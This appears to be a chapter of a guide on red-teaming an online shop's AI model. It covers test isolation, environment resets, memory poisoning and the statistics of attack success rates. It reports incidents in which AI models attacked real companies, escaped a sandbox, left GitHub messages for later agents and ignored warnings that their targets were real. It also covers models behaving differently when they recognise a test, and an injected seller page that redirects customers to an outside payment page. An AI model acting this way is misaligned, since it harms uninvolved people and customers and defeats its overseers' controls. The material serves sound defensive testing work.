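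The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular for giving a Meta model internet access. The model exploited a weakness in another company's service. Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that one of the companies had the same name as the test's fictional target. Google says Gemini stopped in each case before doing further damage. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Irregular said it had fixed all known issues weeks earlier. Google says the firm has changed its testing processes.

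AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise that the UK institute ran 122 times with seven models. The institute had deliberately left internet access open so that models could download tools and work under conditions like those of a capable human attacker. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, including an attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project, which a human maintainer rejected. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped the runs within about an hour. The institute found no evidence of harm.

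Open access was only part of the cause. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the task description led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. Anthropic's models likewise had no list of permitted targets, and two of its first three incidents began when a model had trouble reaching its intended target.

AISI now requires a justification for internet access, and it is adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block actions during a run. It also checks that the intended solution works. Anthropic paused its external cybersecurity tests and resumed them under new rules. Under these rules, internet access is off by default, testers verify the configuration before every evaluation, and a monitor ends any run that leaves the permitted scope. Prompts must state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access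 the internet", rather than claim that there is no connection, which may be false.

These measures would probably have prevented the cases that began with an open connection. They offer less protection against the kind of escape OpenAI disclosed in July, when its models used a previously unknown vulnerability to get out of a sealed environment. A check before the run can't find a vulnerability nobody knows about, so Anthropic has also strengthened the sandboxes.

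The shop should put scope instructions only in its attacking agent's prompt, because adding them to the assistant's system prompt would change the system being tested.

### Realism, control and models that recognise a test

Results from a realistic environment are more likely to hold for the live system, but realism can also make a test more dangerous. For example, a convincing company name may belong to a real company. In an artificial environment, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently than it would with customers.

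Models reason about whether their surroundings are real, and their conclusions affect what they do. In the September assessment, Anthropic describes a simulated version of its most serious incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, still took harmful actions in the simulation, though substantially less often, and in every case only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, which is why Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to real systems. They might have stopped if they had concluded that the target was real, or they might have found a reason to continue.

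The evidence on Mythos 5 suggests that what a model says it believes is a poor guide to how it will act. In July, Anthropic said the incidents happened because its models mistook real systems for part of the exercise, but it later withdrew that explanation as too strong. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record and made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly behaved the same. It stopped only when they gave it unambiguous evidence.

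Further tests in October supported the same conclusion. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack on the software project in 83% of Anthropic's replays from one point in the record, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. AISI found that Mythos 5 continued even after being told repeatedly that its targets were real people with no part in the test. Recognising a test therefore explains only some of a model's behaviour, and how much varies between models.

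Researchers have begun to measure how realistic their tests look. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a "realism win rate", based on how easily someone can distinguish the record of a test from a record of real use. The company used it to measure how realism changes when a testing program gets resources from real deployments.

The shop could run a simpler comparison between two versions of the environment. In one, the customer is called Test User A, has no earlier orders and receives a link ending in `.test`, which is reserved for testing. In the other, the customer has an ordinary name and a few years of purchases, and the link goes to a plausible web address that the testers have registered. If the same attack succeeds much more often in one version, the assistant's behaviour depends on details that a real attacker could change, and the team should rely on the realistic version.

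Making these details realistic doesn't weaken the isolation. The assistant reads names, order histories and help pages, but it never sees the network rules, the relay that holds the key or the program that replaces the card company. Realism and control conflict more when an agent browses the web, because blocked pages are a clue that it's in a test. The team can store copies of the pages the agent is likely to need and serve them inside the environment, but the agent will still be blocked if it requests a page that wasn't stored.

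## What has to be reset between attempts?

The shop's team plans to try each attack ten times. The ten results count as separate evidence only if no attempt changes the conditions for the next one, so the testers need to reset the environment to a known starting state between attempts. The model's replies will still vary at random, but they will no longer depend on earlier attempts.

### How leftovers distort the count

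Suppose the developers give the assistant a long-term memory, a store of notes that it writes during one conversation and reads at the start of the next. The testers upload a seller's page with a hidden instruction to send customers to an outside payment page. In attempts 1 and 2, the assistant ignores the instruction. In attempt 3, it gives the customer the link and saves a note that all returns go through that payment page. In attempts 4 to 10, it reads the note before the customer types anything and gives out the link every time.

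The harness counts eight successes in ten attempts, but only attempt 3 was an independent success, because the other seven depended on the note. Only three attempts tested a fresh assistant, and one success in three is far too little evidence to tell a 10% success rate from an 80% one.

Leftover state can also hide a working attack. Suppose the testers obtain a $400 refund on order 4417, then send the same message nine more times about the same order. The refund function rejects every later request because there is nothing left to refund. The harness records one success in ten for an attack that might work every time. The shop's fraud rules can have the same effect. If they flag customer A after the first large refund and send that customer's later requests to staff, the testers are measuring the fraud rules from attempt 2 onwards.

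### Where an attempt leaves traces

| Place | What an attempt can leave | How to reset it | How to check the reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | Attack text, refusals and promises | Start a new conversation | The logged context holds no earlier messages |
| Long-term memory | Notes about the customer or the shop | Restore the original notes | Read the memory store directly |
| Document index | The planted page and its search entries | Restore the documents and rebuild the index | Search for a phrase that occurs only in the planted text |
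| Database | Refunds, approvals and changed addresses | Restore the seeded copy | Compare every table with the copy |
| Files | Uploads, exports and temporary scripts | Replace the working folder or disk | Compare the list of files and their contents |
| Mailboxes | Confirmations and approval requests | Reload the test mailbox | Count the messages, including sent and deleted ones |
| Account flags | Fraud warnings and lockouts | Restore the flags or use a fresh account | Read the flags in every system that stores them |
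| Response caches | Saved replies and search results | Clear the cache or switch it off | The next request appears in the log as a new model call |
| Rate-limit counters | Part of the message allowance already used | Clear the shop's own counters and wait for the provider's | Read the remaining allowance |

A new conversation is the easiest reset, but it clears only the first row. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) argues that clearing an agent's history can even make things worse. In the shop's case, the assistant would still find the $400 refund when it looked up order 4417, but it would no longer have the history that explained it.

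The document index needs its own check because it usually holds a separate copy of each page's text. If a tester deletes the seller's page but not its copy in the index, the assistant can still retrieve the hidden instruction.

Other people's activity can also undo a reset. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) describes tests in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps that resets its database for every run, and in WorkArena. The WorkArena tests used an online business system that other people could also change, so the reset covered only changes made from the testers' own account. The shop's team would have the same problem in a staging copy that developers were also using.

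### Checking that the reset worked

A reset command can finish without an error and still miss something. Testers can quickly check for this by hashing each table in the seeded database and comparing those hashes with new ones after every reset. They should leave out columns that change with each restore, such as timestamps, or the hashes won't match.

Comparing hashes shows only that the stored data match. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* also tests whether restored copies of AppWorld behave the same way. A fixed script of actions runs in five restored copies and in one environment that continued from the same point without being restored. All six must finish in the same state and receive the same score. The shop could write a similar script that looks up an order, requests a $60 refund and uploads a seller's page.

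The script replaces the model, whose random variation would make the comparison hard to interpret. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), which tests web agents on ten purpose-built websites, also separates variation in the environment from variation in the model. A fixed seed makes the websites respond identically to identical actions, but the model may still choose different actions.

Timing matters too, because some actions finish after the assistant has replied. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) demonstrated this with pairs of runs that used a small local service. The first run in each pair sent the service a request to change a stored value, which the service carried out 0, 25, 100 or 250 milliseconds later. The second run started with fresh task data but used the same service.

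The first run changed the second run's score in all 150 pairs that had a delay. In the other 50, which had no delay, the second run's set-up overwrote the change. The problem disappeared in all 200 pairs when each run stored its value under a separate name. It also disappeared when the second run waited for the change to finish and the program then restored and checked the value. No model took part and the researchers chose the delays, so the experiment shows how contamination can happen but not how often it does.

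The shop's simulated card company could cause the same fault if it processes refunds from a queue. If the harness restores the database while a refund is still waiting, the refund will be recorded in the next attempt's clean copy. The harness should therefore stop sending messages, wait for the queue to empty, restore the database and then check it. Casheekar and Tangirala suggest keeping an "open-effects record", a list of operations and resources that may outlast a run. Each entry includes an identifier, such as a job number, that the harness can use to check whether the operation has finished.

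Casheekar and Tangirala also reviewed the public documentation of ten agent tests. Eight explicitly stated what they reset or deliberately kept, but only three gave explicit evidence that their runs were separate. None fully explained how it handled unfinished operations, although this did not apply to two of them. One reviewer classified all the documentation, and a test may have safeguards that its documentation omits.

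### Choosing a reset method

The times below are rough and depend on how much data the environment holds.

| Method | Typical time | What it clears | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session | Under a second | Conversation history | Everything stored elsewhere |
| Fresh account | Seconds, if prepared in advance | One customer's orders, notes, flags and limits | Documents, notes and caches that customers share |
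| Database restore | Seconds to minutes | Orders, refunds and any flags in the database | Files, mailboxes, caches and queued work |
| Container rebuilt from an image | Seconds to minutes | Files and running programs inside the container | Attached storage and other services |
| Virtual-machine snapshot | Often a minute or more | Everything on the machine | Anything outside the machine |

A virtual machine is a simulated computer, and a snapshot is a saved copy of its state. Restoring a snapshot is the most complete reset method in the table if the whole environment runs on one machine. OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, restores its virtual machine from a snapshot before each task, but Casheekar and Tangirala found nothing in OSWorld's documentation about resetting services outside the machine. A snapshot can also bring back an expired login, so the harness should log in again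 after each restore.

The shop's fraud rules may apply stricter checks to an account created five minutes ago than to one with three years of purchases. The testers should therefore create the accounts in advance and give them similar order histories.

Complete resets can add many hours to a run. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) timed a full run of VisualWebArena, which has 910 tasks on imitation websites. The run took about 68 hours without proper resets and 90 hours with them. After the researchers rewrote the environment so that five copies could work in parallel, the run took just over 12 hours, including resets. If the shop's environment needed 90 seconds to reset, resets for the team's 600 attempts would take 15 hours, or three with five copies.

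The shop can save time by combining reset methods. Each attempt gets a new session, an unused customer and an unused order, while the harness restores the shared documents and memory. The team rebuilds the whole environment before moving to a new attack, or whenever a check fails.

### Running attacks in random order

If the harness runs one attack ten times and then a second attack ten times, anything the first leaves behind can affect the second. Shuffling all 20 attempts prevents leftovers from always helping or hurting the attack that runs last, and it helps the team notice them. In Casheekar and Tangirala's experiment, running the second member of each pair first reduced altered scores from 150 to zero.

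Testers can check the resets by comparing an attack's success rate right after a successful attempt with its success rate right after a failed one. If the resets work, the two rates should differ only by chance. If the attack succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts after a success but only 3 of 30 after a failure, something is probably surviving the reset.

Shuffling can't repair the results, since a note saved in attempt 3 would still affect every later attempt that reads it. The harness can check for such notes by running a control attempt after each success. It resets the environment, leaves out the planted page and sends an ordinary question about a return. If the reply contains the testers' link, the reset has failed.

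The best remedy is to fix the reset and rerun the attempts. If that isn't possible, Casheekar and Tangirala recommend either modelling the connection between runs or counting connected runs as one unit. In the memory example, attempts 3 to 10 would count as one unit, so the result would be one success in three units.

### Attacks that need the memory to survive

Some attacks work only if the assistant keeps memories between conversations. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) describes "sleeper memory poisoning", in which a document or other outside content causes an assistant to save a false memory about the user. The assistant can then act on that memory in a later conversation, when the original content is gone. The researchers got ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to save such memories. If the shop's testers cleared the memory after every conversation, they would never see the assistant act on a false memory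 in a later one.

For these attacks, the whole sequence of conversations counts as one attempt, and the reset comes after the last conversation. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark of memory poisoning, follows this design. The agent starts each sequence with an empty memory and works through several sessions in a fixed order. Before each session, it retrieves notes from the memory that the previous session left. With M_t for the memory after session t and x_t for the user's message in that session, the rule is:

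`M_0 = empty, and notes for session t = retrieve(M_(t-1), x_t)`

If the agent reads the attacker's text in session 2, the text can enter M_2 and influence session 3 and any session after it.

In the shop's version, a customer asks about a return on Monday, and the assistant reads the seller's page. The testers then delete the page and its index entry. On Tuesday, the same customer asks about a different return, and the attempt succeeds if the assistant gives out the testers' link. The harness clears the memory after each attempt, so ten attempts require 20 conversations and ten resets.

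The team should count separately how often the assistant saved the false note and how often it later used it, because developers can address the first fault by restricting what the assistant writes to memory and the second by restricting what it retrieves. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that saving and retrieving notes more freely helps agents with long tasks but gives attackers more opportunities. It also found that existing defences against prompt injection only partly covered memory poisoning.

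The eight successes in the earlier example are therefore still worth reporting, but not as an 80% success rate. They show that one injection affected seven later conversations. If those conversations belonged to different customers, the assistant was sharing notes between accounts, and one seller's injection could affect every customer who asked about a return.

### What testers cannot reset

A team that rents a model can't restore last week's version after the provider has changed it. Creating a new test customer doesn't clear the provider's abuse records either, because those records are tied to the shop's account with the provider. Opening new provider accounts to escape the records could break the terms of use, so the team should ask the provider what it has flagged.

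Anything an agent leaves on the public internet also survives a reset. During the AISI exercise in July 2026, one agent left public messages on GitHub, a website for sharing code, explaining how to reuse its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them. AISI had to work with GitHub to remove what the agent had left.

Live websites change for reasons unrelated to the test. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that about 10% of OSWorld's tasks rely on live internet data. The version of OSWorld for AISI's Inspect program leaves out tasks that need the network if testers don't allow network access, according to UK Government BEIS's *OSWorld*. It also excludes the tasks for one email program, because the stored logins no longer work and the resulting error windows distract the model. Snorkel AI reports that OSWorld 2.0 instead hosts its own copies of 31 commonly used websites.

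To detect changes in conditions that nobody can restore, the shop can repeat one reference attack at the start, middle and end of the test. If its success rate changes by more than chance would explain, something outside the team's control has probably changed, and the team should avoid comparing early attacks with late ones.

### What audits of agent benchmarks found

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that website changes had broken 13 of OSWorld's 46 Chrome tasks, so the benchmark understated a leading open-source agent's success rate on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points. Their checklist for benchmark developers also includes clearing all old data before each task. KernelBench, which tests whether agents can write fast GPU code, had left the correct answers in GPU memory, where an agent's code could read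 them.

A later audit, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026), re-examined each of 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures and judged 23 of the scores wrong. In 16 of these runs, the agent had completed the task but the scoring program rejected the result. In the other seven, the task itself was broken. Five of those seven were among the audit's 23 runs from AssistantBench. That benchmark sends agents to the live web, where they met dead search engines and CAPTCHAs meant to keep out bots. The audit covered only runs scored as failures, so it couldn't detect false successes like those from the shop's memory note.

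There is less evidence about how much leftover state changes scores. *Let's Think in Two Steps* traces some failures in published test records to cookies and session data from earlier runs. After the researchers repaired VisualWebArena, the same agent's success rate rose from 41% to 47%. The repairs included proper resets, but they also corrected scoring rules and made drop-down menus work, so how much the resets contributed is unknown. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) flags at least one task in which the previous run may have affected the next.

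Computing resources can change a score even when every run starts from the same state. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) compares six resource settings on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents solve by typing commands, with the same model, harness and tasks. Under the strictest limits, the system shut down any container that exceeded the recommended resources, and infrastructure errors spoiled 5.8% of tasks. With no limits, errors fell to 0.5% and the success rate was 6 percentage points higher.

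Fewer crashes explain only part of that gain. Up to three times the recommended resources, errors fell but success rates barely changed, because most of the agents that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, agents could use approaches that needed more memory, such as installing large software packages. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, a test of repairing software, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points. Anthropic also noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, probably because the model's response times changed with traffic, but did not measure the variation. Anthropic suggests running tests at different times of day and on several days.

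Terminal-Bench later used Anthropic's method to set new time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0, which produces fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0. The shop can set its memory and processor limits from the same trial run as its time limit. If the memory limit is too low, a document search could crash before the assistant reads the seller's page, and the harness would record a failed attack.

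## How many attempts are needed, and what does a success rate show?

The shop's team tentatively planned ten attempts for each attack. Whether ten is enough depends on how often the attack works. An attack that works half the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in ten attempts. One that works 1% of the time will probably fail all ten, and the team might drop an attack that a persistent customer could still use to get $400.

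### From one attempt to many

The one-shot rate, written p, is the probability that a single attempt succeeds, so a single attempt fails with probability 1 - p. If no attempt affects another, which is the purpose of the resets, two attempts both fail with probability (1 - p) × (1 - p), and k attempts all fail with probability (1 - p)^k. In every other case at least one attempt succeeds, so the at-least-one-in-k rate is:

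`1 - (1 - p)^k`

For example, if an attack succeeds on 1% of attempts (p = 0.01), the chance that it succeeds at least once in 392 attempts (k = 392) is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 0.98.

| One-shot rate | At least one in 10 | At least one in 100 | At least one in 392 | Attempts for a 95% chance of a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 5 |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 29 |
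| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 98% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 32% | 2,995 |

The last column comes from solving (1 - p)^k = 0.05 for k and rounding up. With ten attempts, the shop's team would miss an attack that has a 10% success rate about 35% of the time, compared with about 4% for 30 attempts.

The two rates suit different attackers. A fraudster can keep asking for a refund until the shop locks the account, so the team should set k to the number of tries the shop allows. The one-shot rate is more useful for a seller's planted instruction, because every customer who asks about a return is a new attempt and the damage grows with the number of successes. At p = 0.01, about ten of every 1,000 customers who ask would receive the link to the outside payment page.

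### Why an average rate misleads

Suppose the team has two sets of ten attacks, both with an average one-shot success rate of 10%. In the first set, every attack works 10% of the time. In the second, one attack always works and the other nine never do. After ten attempts per attack, the team can expect six or seven attacks from the first set to have worked at least once, but only one from the second. The formula gives 65% for both, which is right for the first set and far too high for the second. It overstates the result whenever the attacks' success rates differ, because extra attempts add nothing to an attack that always works or one that never does.

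*Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues, 2025) measured how much success rates differ between attacks. A May 2024 version of GPT-4o wrote 384 attacks, and the researchers repeated each one word for word 50 times against a target that ran on the same model. Many attacks had success rates near zero, while others succeeded relatively often. Trying each attack once would have given roughly the same average, but it couldn't have shown whether that average came from a few reliable attacks or many unreliable ones.

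The researchers chose 384 attacks to keep the margin of error on the average within 5 percentage points. They repeated each attack 50 times, making 19,200 attempts. They chose 50 mainly to save computing, and found that further repeats barely changed their estimates. Still, 50 repeats can leave an individual attack's rate uncertain by up to 14 points in either direction, so a small difference between two attacks means little. GPT-4o also judged its own replies, and newer models may behave differently, so the uneven pattern is better evidence than the exact rates.

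Freenor and colleagues then picked pairs of attacks with similar wording but very different success rates, and had a model use them to improve the instructions for writing attacks. This worked better than using pairs chosen from single attempts, in which a weak attack can succeed by luck. The shop's testers could make the same comparison by hand to find which phrase in a fake approval makes the attack succeed.

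The formula can overestimate how often repeated attempts succeed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in a test by the security company Gray Swan, strong injections succeeded against the model 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. Starting from 4.7%, the formula gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. Some injections or tasks probably had almost no chance of success however often the attacker tried. The figures could also have been lower because the attempts weren't independent of each other.

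Variation between requests can also change which attack looks stronger. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested two jailbreak methods on GPT-4.1-mini. One called ADV-LLM did better on a single attempt, but the other, which makes small random changes to the text, had overtaken it by 15 attempts.

Feng and colleagues also offer a way to predict the effect of many attempts from a smaller number. They assume that the one-shot rates of different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1, and fit the curve to the results of n attempts per request. The share of requests that succeed at least once in a larger number of attempts, N, is then roughly:

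`rate at N = 1 - (1 - rate at n) × (n / N)^α`

The fitted number α is small when many requests have one-shot success rates very close to zero, and extra attempts then raise the overall success rate slowly. If 60% of requests succeed at least once in 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the formula predicts that 84% will succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. In the researchers' tests, predictions of this kind were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

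The prediction depends on the shape of the curve. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes an attack that worked on nearly every try for some requests and never worked in 100 tries for many others. A beta distribution can't represent a group of requests with a success rate of exactly zero, so the researchers had to add that group separately. A team should therefore look at the success rates for individual requests before extrapolating.

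### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing two success rates shows which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, only if two conditions hold. The first, which they call conceptual coherence, is that the rates estimate quantities worth comparing. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate measures its quantity accurately. They liken a failure of the first condition to a medical trial that compares survival after two years on a new drug with survival after three years on the old one. Adding patients would make both numbers more precise but still wouldn't show which drug was better.

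They found such a mismatch in a well-known jailbreaking paper, which reported success rates of 0.89 for its own method, Generation Exploitation, and 0.31 for an older method, GCG, on the model Llama 2 13B Chat. Generation Exploitation varies the settings that control sampling. It collected 392 replies to each request, eight under each of 49 settings. A scoring model picked the most promising reply, and a judge decided whether it counted as a success. GCG, which searches for a string of characters to add to the request, ran for 500 steps and then got one reply.

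The 0.89 is therefore close to the rate at which at least one of 392 attempts succeeds, while the 0.31 is the success rate for a single attempt. A request that succeeds on only 1% of attempts would have had a 98% chance of counting as a success for Generation Exploitation. A fairer test would also give GCG 392 attempts, using 392 of the strings it produced during its search. GCG might still have the lower success rate, but the published figures don't show whether it would.

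To find out what effect the varied settings had, Chouldechova and colleagues collected 49 replies to each of 100 requests under every setting, using two sizes of Llama 2. The success rate for a single try stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose steadily with temperature. A higher temperature made many requests less likely to succeed on any one try, but it gave others a small chance where they had almost none, and many of those succeeded at least once in 49 tries.

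Repeating a plain request many times can work about as well as a sophisticated attack. The researchers sent Llama 2 7B Chat 160 requests from another study, without any jailbreak and at a very high temperature, and 83% of them succeeded at least once in 50 tries. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the original study reached 88% with about as many tries, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, and Llama 2 is an old model. Still, anyone who tests a new attack with many tries should also repeat the unmodified request the same number of times.

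Poorly chosen requests can make a success rate invalid. Some of the 160 supposedly harmful requests asked for help with things like using adult dating apps, which a model may give without breaking any reasonable policy. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's rules. They judged that answering one would clearly violate the rules, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. If a test counts answers to harmless questions as successful attacks, its success rate measures helpfulness as well as vulnerability.

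In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) reversed the ranking of two attacks by changing how many replies each could collect. They tested the attacks with 50 harmful requests on Vicuna 7B, a small open model. DeepInception, which hides a request inside a layered science-fiction story, succeeded on 32% of requests with one reply each. A method that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64%, with up to 25 replies each. With up to five replies per request for both methods, DeepInception succeeded on 66% and the rewriting method on 16%. The new limit also cut the rewriting method from five separate searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

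### How a judge's errors change the rate

Let a be the true success rate. A judge recognises some share of the real successes, its true positive rate (TPR), and wrongly counts some share of the failures as successes, its false positive rate (FPR). The average attack success rate that a team would observe over many attempts is the sum of the two contributions:

`E(ASR) = TPR × a + FPR × (1 - a)`

Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to two systems that both have a true rate of 0.5. The judge is right about 80% of each system's replies, yet on average it reports 0.60 for one and 0.46 for the other. The table shows error rates that would produce these figures.

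| | True rate | TPR | FPR | Judge's accuracy | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| System B | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

A team that trusted the reported rates would conclude that system A is safer, although the only difference is how the judge scores the replies. To correct for this, people can label a sample of replies from each system and use the labels to estimate the judge's TPR and FPR for that system. Solving the formula for a then gives (ASR - FPR) / (TPR - FPR), which is 0.5 for both systems. The correction is unreliable when TPR and FPR are close, because a small error in either estimate then changes the result greatly.

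A judge's error rate can differ between target models. Chouldechova and colleagues mention an earlier finding that two judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models. Error rates also vary between attacks. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. A judge that only looks for refusal phrases gave it a success rate of 96.0%, the highest of eight attacks, while a judge model with detailed written criteria gave it 2.7%, the lowest. The researchers read 50 replies from one target and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

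More attempts make it more likely that at least one refusal will be wrongly recorded as a success. If a judge makes this mistake on 1% of refusals, a system that refuses every time still has a 63% chance of at least one recorded success in 100 attempts. Nguyen and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B with 50 unmodified harmful requests, sending each one 100 times. The share of requests with at least one success was 100% according to a search for refusal phrases, 80% according to a trained classifier and 50% according to a judge model. One of the researchers estimated it at about 42% from an informal reading. Some replies that the phrase search counted as successes were incoherent text containing words from the request.

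When payment records can't show whether an attempt succeeded, the shop should have a person read every success that a judge reports after a long run of failures.

### Confidence intervals and runs without a success

Chance affects the measured success rate even if the judge makes no mistakes. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, if the experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true rate. For 30 successes in 200 independent attempts, the estimate is 15% and the interval runs from about 11% to 21%. The table shows how slowly the interval narrows as the number of attempts increases.

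| Independent attempts | Interval when 10% of them succeed | Upper bound when none succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3% to 44.5% | 25.9% |
| 100 | 4.9% to 17.6% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 8.2% to 12.0% | 0.3% |

If an attack succeeds once in ten attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to nearly half. Ten attempts are therefore too few if the team wants to publish a rate for a particular attack.

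Each bound in the last column is the highest true success rate at which a run with no successes would still have at least a 5% chance of happening. If the true rate is p, the probability of n independent failures in a row is (1 - p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives 1 - 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. For example, if 600 independent attempts all fail, the upper 95% bound is about 0.5%.

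A bound of 0.5% may still be too high. If the shop repeated one refund attack 600 times without success, the true success rate could still be just under 0.5%. At that rate, someone who sent the same message 392 times would have about an 86% chance of getting at least one refund.

Reports sometimes give a perfect score with no margin of error. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a test of 300 harmful requests about elections. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 gave harmless responses 99.67% of the time, with a margin of 0.66 percentage points, which fits a single failure. Claude Opus 5 scored 100%, with no margin given. The usual formula for a margin of error returns zero when every result is the same, but the rule of three gives Opus 5 an upper bound of 1% harmful responses. It would be very hard to show that one failure in 300 is statistically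 different from none.

Bootstrapping has the same weakness. It estimates uncertainty by randomly drawing new samples from the results, so if every result is a failure, every new sample contains only failures. In one case, *Depth, Not Breadth* gives a bootstrap interval of 0% to 0% but an exact upper bound of 3.6%. That upper bound matches zero successes in 100 attempts on a two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end, compared with 5% for a one-sided bound.

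### Why repeats are not new attacks

The shop's 600 attempts consist of 60 attacks with ten repeats each. If all 600 fail, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.5% for the average success rate of those 60 attacks. That bound doesn't apply to attacks the team never wrote. Because the run contains only 60 different attacks, the team can rule out only that more than about 5% of similar attacks work reliably. Even this assumes that new attacks would come from the same source as the old ones, so it doesn't cover a customer who thinks of an attack that none of the testers did.

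When some attacks succeed and others fail, the evidence lies somewhere between 60 and 600 independent attempts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction from survey research:

`effective number = n / (1 + (m - 1) × ρ)`

Here n is the total number of attempts and m is the number of repeats per attack. The correlation ρ is 0 if repeats of one attack are no more alike than attempts with different attacks, and 1 if every repeat of an attack gives the same result. The shop's 600 attempts are equivalent to about 109 independent ones if ρ = 0.5, and to 60 if ρ = 1. The same correction applies to supposedly different prompts that came from a few templates. Kaur regards the effective number as an approximation and recommends calculating intervals with a statistical model that represents the groups directly.

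Counting the wrong unit can make a result impossible to interpret. Kaur gives the example of the Claude 2 model card, which reports harmful responses for four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had collected five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, so four out of 328 is the share of prompts that failed. Users receive individual responses, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses, so their share is unknown.

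How a team should divide its attempts depends on what it wants to learn. To estimate how often attacks of a certain type succeed, the team learns more from trying 600 different attacks once each than from trying 60 attacks ten times each. To find out whether one attack is reliable enough for a fraudster to use, the team needs to repeat that attack. The shop could try each attack ten times first, then run the promising ones a few hundred times.

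The second run's figures should replace the first run's. Suppose each of the 60 attacks has a true success rate of 10% and is tried ten times. There is a 54% chance that at least one of them succeeds four or more times by luck alone. If the team picked that attack and reported its success rate as 40%, the reported rate would be four times the true one.

### What a clean result can prove

Kaur argues that safety benchmarks "are informative about a specific and computable set of propositions". A team can work out these propositions before it runs the test. Kaur accepts many criticisms of AI safety testing, including those by Chouldechova and colleagues, but rejects some critics' conclusion that a test without failures is close to worthless.

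Kaur's main example uses 520 prompts, the same number as AdvBench, a popular collection of harmful requests. The value of a clean result depends on how common the harm would be in an unsafe model.

| | Harm rate of 1% | Harm rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a model with this rate produces no harmful reply to 520 prompts | 0.5% | 59.4% |
| How far a clean result shifts the odds towards half this rate | 13.7 times | 1.3 times |
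| Prompts needed to reduce the chance in the first row below 5% | 299 | 2,995 |
| Prompts needed to shift the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 |

The second row compares two possible harm rates, such as 1% and 0.5%. A model with the lower rate is 13.7 times as likely to get through 520 prompts without a harmful reply, so a clean result is good evidence for the lower rate. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, both models would often produce a clean result, so it is very weak evidence for the lower rate. The rule of three still applies, and zero harmful replies to 520 prompts gives an upper bound of 0.57%, or about one in 174.

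Comparing two models' harm rates is harder than setting a bound on one model's rate. If one model has a harm rate of 1% and another has a rate of 0.5%, a test with 520 prompts would detect the difference only 22.6% of the time. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting it would take about 3,679 prompts per model.

Kaur also claims that, at a harm rate of 1%, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed failure. The arithmetic is correct but easy to misread. A model with a 1% rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a single failure also favours the lower rate, though less strongly than a clean result does. At 0.1%, a failure favours the higher rate, and it shifts the odds more than a clean result does. A failure that testers can reproduce proves that the system is capable of it, whatever the rate and however many other results are clean.

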